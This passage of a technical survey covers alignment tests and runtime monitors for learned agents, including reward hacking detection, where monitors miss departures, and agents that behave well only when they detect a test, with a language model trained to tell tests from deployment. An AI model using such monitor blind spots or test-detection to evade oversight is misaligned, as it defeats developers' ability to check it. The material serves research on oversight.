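| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 90 |
| All four | – | – | 100 → 43 | 100 → 50 |

Good feedback of other types made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. The simulated expert in that test was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 0.1$, but the method assumed $\beta = 10$, so it treated an almost random walk as a series of deliberate choices. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward when the expert's policy is known exactly, but here the method had only one demonstration on each grid.

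The experiment does not separate the harm done by the wrong assumption from the harm done by the noise itself. To separate them, Baur and colleagues would have needed a version of the method that was given the feedback's true noise level.

### Questions that identify an aligned agent

A person can examine the agent instead of its reward function. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this to a driving test, with a short set of questions that any agent can take. They call an agent aligned with a person in a given environment if the agent's policy is optimal there under the person's reward.

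They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, with weights $w$ for the person and $w'$ for the agent. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted feature totals from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the person's optimal policy. By the agent's reward, this course is worth $w' \cdot \Phi(s,a)$. The test requires that

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

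for every state $s$, every action $a$ that the person considers best there, and every action $b$ that the person does not.

If all these conditions hold, no single departure from the person's policy gets the agent more reward. A policy that no single departure improves is optimal, so the person's policy is also optimal for the agent. Because the inequalities are strict, every action that is suboptimal for the person is also suboptimal for the agent, so an agent that maximises its reward never takes one. If the conditions required only "at least 0" instead of "more than 0", the all-zero reward would pass, although an agent with that reward might do anything.

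Each condition restricts the agent's weights to a half-space, which is one side of a plane through the origin. The aligned weights are those in all the half-spaces.

Suppose a driver's reward is −1 for each minute of driving and −4 for each toll. The next table lists four junctions and the resulting conditions on an agent's weights for minutes, $w_m$, and tolls, $w_t$.

| Junction | The driver's choice, compared with the alternative | Condition |
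|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes shorter, one more toll | $-10w_m + w_t > 0$ |
| 2 | 2 minutes longer, one toll fewer | $2w_m - w_t > 0$ |
| 3 | 5 minutes shorter, same tolls | $-5w_m > 0$ |
| 4 | 20 minutes shorter, one more toll | $-20w_m + w_t > 0$ |

Adding the conditions for junctions 1 and 2 gives $-8w_m > 0$, so $w_m$ must be negative. This implies the condition at junction 3 and also the one at junction 4, which is the condition at junction 1 plus $-10w_m$. The test therefore needs only two questions: whether the agent would pay a toll to save 10 minutes, and whether it would pay one to save 2. An agent that answers yes to the first and no to the second dislikes driving and treats a toll as equal to between 2 and 10 minutes of it, though not necessarily the driver's figure of 4.

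In larger problems, a linear program finds the redundant conditions. For each condition, it looks for weights that break it but satisfy all the others. If there are none, the condition can be removed. In a grid where an agent had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, Brown and colleagues needed only two questions. One checked that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk than enter the water.

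If the agent can report its weights, the tester needs to ask only one question. If it can report only the reward of individual states, the tester can solve for the weights after at most $k$ questions, where $k$ is the number of features. The tester can also ask the agent to choose between pairs of routes, as in the toll example. When the person has only one best action in every state, the conditions identify the aligned agents exactly. If several actions tie for best, the test can fail an agent that would behave well, because it requires every tied action to beat all the worse ones.

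Passing such a test shows only that the agent does well in the environment the test was built for. Brown and colleagues also describe a test for all environments that share the same states and reward. For example, if the person's reward is scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, two environments can test how the agent values a state worth 0.6. In the first, the agent can stay in that state or gamble on a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst. In the second, the chance of the best state is 65%. An agent that refuses the first gamble and accepts the second must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own scale, unless it is indifferent between all states.

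If the agent does this for every state, its scaled reward is within 0.05 of the person's everywhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it can then lose at most $2 \times 0.05/(1-0.9) = 1$, where the highest possible return is 10. The test needs only two environments, but the tester must be able to build them and see the agent's whole policy in each.

### How often the short tests are wrong

In random grids, tests based on an agent's reward weights or its choices between routes made no mistakes, as the theory predicts. Often, though, a tester can only put an agent in a situation and see what it does. Brown and colleagues proved that no finite number of such observations can establish exact alignment, because an agent that acts at random might choose correctly every time.

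None of the three ways of choosing the situations ever failed an aligned agent, but all could pass a misaligned one. Testing only the states behind the non-redundant conditions took few questions but passed some misaligned agents. Testing the agent along whole routes chosen to teach the reward almost always gave the right verdict but took more questions. Testing every state where a wrong action would be costly took the most questions, because many of those states tested the same thing.

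People usually cannot write down their weights either, so Brown and colleagues built tests from a person's choices between pairs of short simulated drives. They dropped pairs that the person seemed to value almost equally, since an agent could get those wrong without much harm. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them had only six questions. But the researchers had labelled an agent as aligned if it agreed with the person on a much longer list of similar questions. The result therefore shows that a short test can replace a long one, but leaves open whether the agents that passed would drive well.

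In a pilot study, the researchers gave their own preferences and reached at most 72% accuracy on a set of agents chosen so that about half were aligned. Dropping more of the close pairs improved accuracy at first, because noisy questions caused fewer aligned agents to fail, but after a point it let too many misaligned agents pass. The researchers judged whether each agent was really aligned from one planned drive, a procedure they call unjustified.

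All these tests assume that the agent and the person share a set of features, though Brown and colleagues expect an approximate match to be useful. The guarantees also require the agent to act optimally on the same reward that determines its answers. An agent that has learned to give good answers but acts on something else would still pass the tests.

### Mistakes or missing information

A developer should consider whether the data are complete before blaming the expert for choices that look wrong. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, an IRL method infers that B is better, and the doctors appear to be wrong a quarter of the time. A learner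 that maximises the resulting reward gives everybody B, which is the wrong treatment for one patient in four.

Their method measures how much extra information would make the expert's choices look close to optimal. It first fits an ordinary reward $\bar r(x,a)$ to the recorded observations $x$ and actions $a$, and freezes it. It then adds a separate adjustment for each episode $n$, such as one patient's stay in hospital:

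$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{k} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}$$

The function $\kappa(x,\mu_k)$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near a chosen point $\mu_k$ and close to 0 far away, so each number $z_{n,k,a}$ changes the reward of one action in one region. The method searches for small adjustments that explain the remaining actions. It then estimates how much is missing by summing the absolute values of these adjustments and averaging over episodes.

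Benac and colleagues tested this by hiding information from the method. In three navigation tasks, they withheld what the expert knew about whether to turn left or right at certain points. They also hid measurements in a cancer simulator and in real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The accuracy figures are the percentage of the expert's actions that each reward predicts. For the navigation tasks, the figures cover only the areas where the expert had to choose a direction.

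| Task and available information | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy, with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden choice | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden choice used twice | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate hidden choices | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one measurement | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time and two measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
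| Cancer, time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded measurements | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and uninformative measurements | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. In the intensive-care test, the method could set up to 120 numbers for each stay, so it was bound to fit the recorded actions better. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It was about the same whether the expert used one hidden fact once or twice, but more than doubled when there were two separate hidden facts. It also fell as useful measurements became available, but hardly changed when Benac and colleagues added measurements with little bearing on treatment.

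Benac and colleagues assume that the expert is close to optimal and measure what would have to be missing for that to be true, so their method does not test whether the expert is competent. Even with all the recorded measurements included, the intensive-care data required adjustments of 5.63. These could reflect something the doctors saw at the bedside, but disagreements between doctors or plain mistakes would also require adjustments.

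Small adjustments do not prove that the expert is unbiased. If every expert in the data makes the same mistake in the same situation, the ordinary reward can fit that mistake in the first stage, so no adjustment is needed to account for it.

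## Detecting departures while agents are running

Checks before release cover only the situations someone thought to test. Once agents are running, developers can also monitor whether they still behave like the expert. Developers usually cannot measure the true reward at this stage, so they have to rely on the agents' actions and the situations in which the agents take them.

### Comparing a suspect policy with a trusted one

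Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed an early benchmark for this task. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring and the video game *Riverraid*. They designed the rewards by hand instead of inferring them from an expert, so their experiments show the effects of acting on a wrong reward, whatever the source of the error.

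They then trained increasingly capable agents, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these it fell suddenly. In a traffic task that rewarded average speed, small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, as in the traffic task that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. Someone who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this change. In most cases the faulty reward was still positively correlated with the true one.

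In the benchmark, a detector gets one trusted policy with moderate performance and must identify which other policies are problematic. Pan and colleagues' own detectors run the suspect policy and regularly compare the probabilities that it and the trusted policy give to each action in the current situation. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, which are both zero when the probabilities are equal. A policy's score is the mean or the range of these differences over the run.

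The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a random problematic policy scores higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
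| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector scored below 60 on at least one task. On the pandemic task, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did worse than guessing, while the range of the Hellinger distance did well. Perhaps the problematic policies there mostly agreed with the trusted one but differed sharply on a few days, and averaging diluted those differences. A developer would not know in advance which measure to choose.

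The numbers are also rough because each task had at most 23 policies. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier. The detectors need the suspect policy's action probabilities, which a developer may not have for someone else's agent.

### Adding up evidence from single actions

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a test that needs only the suspect's actions. The monitor must know the expert's policy $\pi$ and choose an alternative $\pi^{(1)}$ that describes the suspected departure. After each action, the monitor updates the likelihood ratio

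$$M_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi^{(1)}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)},$$

which measures how much better the alternative explains the actions so far. It starts at 1.

Suppose the expert picks action A 90% of the time and action B otherwise, while a faulty learner picks A only 70% of the time. Each A then multiplies the ratio by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$, and each B multiplies it by $0.3/0.1 = 3$. If the agent really follows the expert's policy, the average factor is

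$$0.9 \times \frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 1,$$

so the expected value of the ratio stays at 1. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that such a ratio ever reaches $b$ is at most $1/b$. A monitor that raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every action would not give this guarantee, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

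If the agent follows the faulty policy, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

$$0.7 \log\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.154$$

per decision. This is the KL divergence between the two policies. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so detection takes about $3.0/0.154 \approx 20$ decisions. The true average is slightly higher because the ratio usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Gauthier and colleagues' theorem allows for this by adding the largest possible step, $\log 3$, to the 3.0, which gives an upper bound of 27 decisions. Individual runs vary a lot. Three Bs at the start are enough to raise the alarm, and an agent that follows the expert picks them one time in a thousand.

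With $n$ agents, the chance of any false alarm is at most $n/b$, so the monitor sets the threshold $b$ to $n/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable chance. For 100 agents and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 2,000. Its natural logarithm is 7.6, so detecting a faulty agent takes about 50 decisions, and the theorem's bound is 57. Detection time grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so monitoring a hundred times as many agents adds only about 30 decisions.

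A less strict standard allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms. If ten of the 100 agents have high ratios at the same time, each of those ratios needs to reach only 200 instead of 2,000. Gauthier and colleagues proved that this rule never raises its first alarm later than the strict one. The less strict rule suits groups in which many agents have learned from the same faulty reward.

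If all 100 agents might share one faulty policy, and they choose their actions independently, the monitor can also multiply their ratios together. If they all have the fault, the logarithm of the product grows by about 15 per round, so one round is usually enough to detect it. But if only one agent is faulty, the other 99 lower the logarithm by more than 11 per round, which hides the fault.

Small departures take much longer to detect than large ones. In a simulated football game on a small grid, Gauthier and colleagues mixed an attacker's equilibrium policy with a share $\varepsilon$ of a more timid one. Detection time grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, as their theory predicts, so halving $\varepsilon$ made detection take about four times as long.

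### When nobody knows what the departure looks like

The example assumed that the monitor knew the faulty policy exactly, which is rarely true. Suppose the monitor still tests for a learner that picks A 70% of the time, but the real one picks it 85% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio then changes by

$$0.85 \log\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.15 \log\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx -0.05$$

per decision. The learner has departed from the expert, but the evidence tends to count in its favour. A learner that always picks A would never raise the alarm at all.

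Gauthier and colleagues address this by averaging the likelihood ratios of many possible alternatives. The average also has an expected value of 1 when the agent follows the expert, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Averaging may delay detection, but only modestly. If the monitor gives equal weight to ten alternatives and one of them is correct, the average is always at least a tenth of the correct alternative's ratio. In the first example, this adds at most $\log 10 / 0.154 \approx 15$ decisions to the estimate of 20.

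They tested this in a simulation where a predator was supposed to wander at random but chased its prey part of the time. The monitor was not told how often the predator chased, so it averaged over a range of values. The detection time still grew in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, the monitor was given a description of how the predator chased, whereas a real developer may not know even what kind of departure to expect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a measure fixed in advance can have little or no power if the behaviour changes in another direction.

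The test also requires the expert's exact policy. A developer has to estimate this from demonstrations, and an error in the estimate can cause false alarms. If the expert picks A 80% of the time but the estimate is 90%, the logarithm of the ratio grows by about 0.019 per decision for an agent that copies the expert perfectly. The monitor will eventually flag that agent, after roughly 160 decisions on average.

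The test takes longer to detect a fault when the agent behaves well at first and changes later. After 100 decisions that follow the expert's policy, the logarithm of the ratio in the first example is about −12. If the agent then switches to the faulty policy, the ratio takes about 76 decisions to return to 1 and another 20 to reach the threshold. Tests called e-detectors are designed for changes that begin partway through, and they control the average time until a false alarm instead of the chance of ever having one.

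### Scoring behaviour with an inferred reward

A developer who has only demonstrations can infer a reward from them and treat low-scoring behaviour as suspicious. Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach. They train a neural network with ten outputs, each of which learns a reward from a different random resample of the demonstrations. An action's normality score is

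$$n(s,a) = \frac{\bar r_\theta(s,a) - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r_\theta(s,a)$ is the mean of the ten rewards, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the reward over all the observations. They flag scores below −2. A more cautious version flags an action only if the ten outputs also roughly agree.

In one test, Oh and Iyengar used GPS records to learn a separate reward for each of ten people, then inserted journeys by other people and labelled some strange detours by hand. In the other, they learned one reward for all 442 taxi drivers in a set of records from Porto. The anomalies were trips of more than 50 minutes, which the researchers shortened so that they could not be identified by length. The table compares the results with the best of the other methods, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal journeys.

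| Method | GPS: anomalies found (%) | GPS: correct alarms (%) | Taxis: anomalies found (%) | Taxis: correct alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 72.0 | 19.9 | 55.5 | 87.1 |
| Inferred reward | 85.0 | 31.4 | 56.6 | 92.4 |
| Inferred reward, cautious version | 84.0 | 35.3 | 53.4 | 93.6 |

The inferred reward did better than reconstruction, but only about one in three of its alarms on the GPS data was correct when one in ten test journeys was an anomaly. When one in twenty was an anomaly, the share of correct alarms fell to 15.8%, or 17.8% for the cautious version. It would probably be lower where departures are rarer.

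Any error in the inferred reward carries over into this method's scores. In the maze with the blocked corridor, a monitor using the inferred reward would score the agent stuck at the wall higher than one that went to the goal. The reward model that overrated the flooded tunnel would give a driver who always took it a better score than normal. Oh and Iyengar look only for unusually low scores, so their method would miss this driver.

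The method is therefore a poor check on a learner trained to maximise the same inferred reward, since such a learner scores well whether or not the reward is right. Comparing the ten outputs does not solve this, because they all rely on the same model of the expert and can share its errors. The cautious version could also miss new kinds of behaviour, because the outputs are likely to disagree about them.

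Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use IRL to look for reward hacking in language models. They compare a model's answers before and after RLHF and infer a reward that explains the change. With $\pi_0$ as the model before training and $\pi_E$ as the model after it, the MCE formula gives, up to scale,

$$R(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt } x,$$

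where $y$ is the answer. This is the same log ratio that the sequential test adds up. It shows which answers became more likely, but not whether the change was good.

To detect hacked answers, Beigi and colleagues break the reward into many features and look for those that contribute unusually much to known hacked answers. The resulting detector ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for a simple threshold on the reward used in training. It needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it may not catch a new kind. They acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same change, and aim only for one that explains it well enough to be useful.

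### Agreement on average and failure in particular cases

Monitors often summarise behaviour, for example by counting how often an agent takes each action. Zhu and Chang (2026) show how such summaries can mislead in *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*. In their hotel-pricing simulator, several programs edited a pricing policy to make it more like a fixed benchmark policy. They received summaries of how the two policies' prices differed in 12 kinds of situation, but had no access to revenue or to the benchmark's price in any single situation.

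Zhu and Chang measured the distance between two sets of price frequencies by adding up the absolute differences, which gives a number from 0 to 2. They applied it in three ways:

- The pooled distance compares the policies' overall mix of prices.
- The per-episode distance compares the mix within each simulated booking period, then averages over periods.
- The reference distance compares the prices that the policies would choose in situations the benchmark reached, within each of the 12 kinds.

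Suppose busy and quiet periods are equally common. The benchmark charges $200 in busy periods and $100 in quiet ones, and a copy does the opposite. The pooled distance is 0 because both charge each price half the time, but the per-episode distance is 2.

The audit covered 5,000 new episodes. Revenue is the average per available room.

| Policy | Revenue | Pooled distance | Per-episode distance | Reference distance |
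|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 108.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Before editing | 102.8 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Edited by a language model | 108.5 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Direct conversion of the summaries | 107.9 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree search | 98.9 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Guided search, larger budget | 99.7 | 0.074 | 0.746 | 0.422 |

Guided search came closest to the benchmark's overall mix of prices, but its policy earned less than the unedited policy it started from. Tree search had the best reference distance and earned even less. The language model's policy had the worst reference distance but earned almost as much as the benchmark. Only the per-episode distance ranked the four edited policies in the same order as revenue, but it was far worse for the unedited policy than for the guided search and tree search policies, which earned less.

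In another test, Zhu and Chang attached the summaries to the wrong situations before giving them to the language model. The resulting policy's pooled distance was 0.294, not much worse than before, but its revenue fell to 94.3. All of these results come from one simulator, and the main language-model result comes from a single run.

The sequential test avoids the simplest form of the problem because it compares each action with what the expert would do in that state. It would quickly flag the hotel that swapped its prices, if the alternative allowed for a swap. But a monitor that uses only the overall frequencies of A and B lacks this advantage.

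### Agents that behave differently when tested

The methods so far assume that an agent's observed behaviour is a fair sample of how it acts elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents that can pick up clues about whether they are being tested. Suppose two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every situation the test covers, but to different behaviour elsewhere. Both then produce test results with the same probabilities, so no analysis of those results can show which objective the agent has.

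The proof is short because it assumes that two such objectives exist. It does not show how likely training is to produce an agent that changes its behaviour outside tests. The result mainly affects how much people can conclude from good test results.

In one simulated example, agents had to cross a grid with deadly lava. Guardrails always surrounded the bridge in the test layouts, but were present only half the time after deployment. One agent always avoided the lava, while another did so only when it detected guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. The failure rates over 100,000 episodes in each setting were as follows.

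| Agent | In tests | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would have distinguished the two agents at once, which more tests with guardrails would not have done. But to design such a test, testers have to know which clue matters.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much such an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. Let $I$ be the mutual information, in natural units, between the clues the agent observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the agent can learn from those clues. The total variation distance between its behaviour in the two settings is at most $\sqrt{2I}$. If guardrails are the only clue in the lava example, $I$ is about 0.22 and the limit is 0.66. The observed difference in failure rates was 0.48. Making tests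 harder to distinguish from ordinary use lowers the limit, and if the agent can learn nothing from the clues, it must behave the same way in both settings.

To show that a real language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to give one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated deployment. It was always correct with the wording used in training. With paraphrased instructions, it gave the correct label only 15.9% of the time, and two thirds of its answers contained neither label. Developers can therefore deliberately train a model to behave this way, although this one responded to particular words more than to the idea of being tested.

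The argument applies to IRL because an inferred reward can only describe the behaviour in the data. If an agent acts differently when tested, a reward inferred from the tests describes only its test behaviour. The same problem affects value alignment verification, where an agent could answer every question correctly and later act in ways that don't match its answers.

Monitoring after deployment helps because it covers the situations that agents actually encounter. A sequential test would soon flag the agent that took shortcuts through the lava, but only after it had started taking them. Monitoring also can't rule out a change in behaviour that depends on a condition that hasn't occurred yet.

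### Separating harmless departures from harmful ones

A departure from the expert's policy can be harmless or even an improvement. If actions A and B are equally good, the learner that picks A 70% of the time loses nothing, but the sequential test flags it as quickly as if B were dangerous. In *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. More capable agents shot less, but they survived longer and scored more points. A detector that compared them with a weaker trusted policy might have flagged them even though they played better.

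Laidlaw and colleagues say a policy trained on a faulty reward is reward hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's. By this standard, with the expert as the base policy, a departure is harmful if it yields a lower true return than the expert's behaviour would. The size of a departure is a poor guide to whether it is harmful, as with the diabetes policy, which lowered insulin doses only slightly.

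Rare but serious errors are especially hard to catch in time. Suppose the expert makes a dangerous choice once in 10,000 decisions and the learner makes it once in 1,000. Even a monitor given both rates needs an average of about 2,100 to 3,800 decisions to detect the change at a 5% false-alarm rate, and by then the learner will have made the dangerous choice two to four times.

A monitor that checks only for forbidden actions avoids alarms about harmless changes but may react late. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) tests this approach against comparing observed with expected behaviour, in a simulation where behaviour first shifted among permitted actions and only later towards a forbidden one. With the same limit on false alarms, the comparison gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, while counting forbidden actions gave 12. The paper limits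 its claim to cases where behaviour visibly changes before the harm. Without such a change, the comparison gives no early warning.

Another option is to test for bad results directly. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test that uses scores for each step to predict whether an agent's current run will end in a wrong answer. It ignores unusual behaviour that leads to a right answer. But if the scores look the same in successful and failed runs, no test based on them can do better than guessing.

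Gauthier and colleagues have a second test, for repeated games, which uses payoffs instead of the expert's policy. It checks whether some agent could gain by switching to another action, that is, whether deviation regret is positive. After each round, the monitor takes the agent's payoff and subtracts what a given alternative action would have earned, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies a running product by $1 - \lambda X$, where $X$ is this difference and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each round counts.

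If $\lambda = 0.1$ and an agent always earns 0.1 less than it could, the total grows by 1% per round. For two agents with two actions each, the monitor tracks four totals, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is $4/0.05 = 80$. Detection takes about 440 rounds. If the agents move to a different equilibrium, the chance of an alarm stays within the permitted 5%.

The payoff test can still miss harm, for example when two stag hunters both switch to hunting hare, which is a worse equilibrium. The monitor also has to know what each alternative action would have earned. If those payoffs come from an inferred reward, behaviour that is bad under the true reward can again pass the test.
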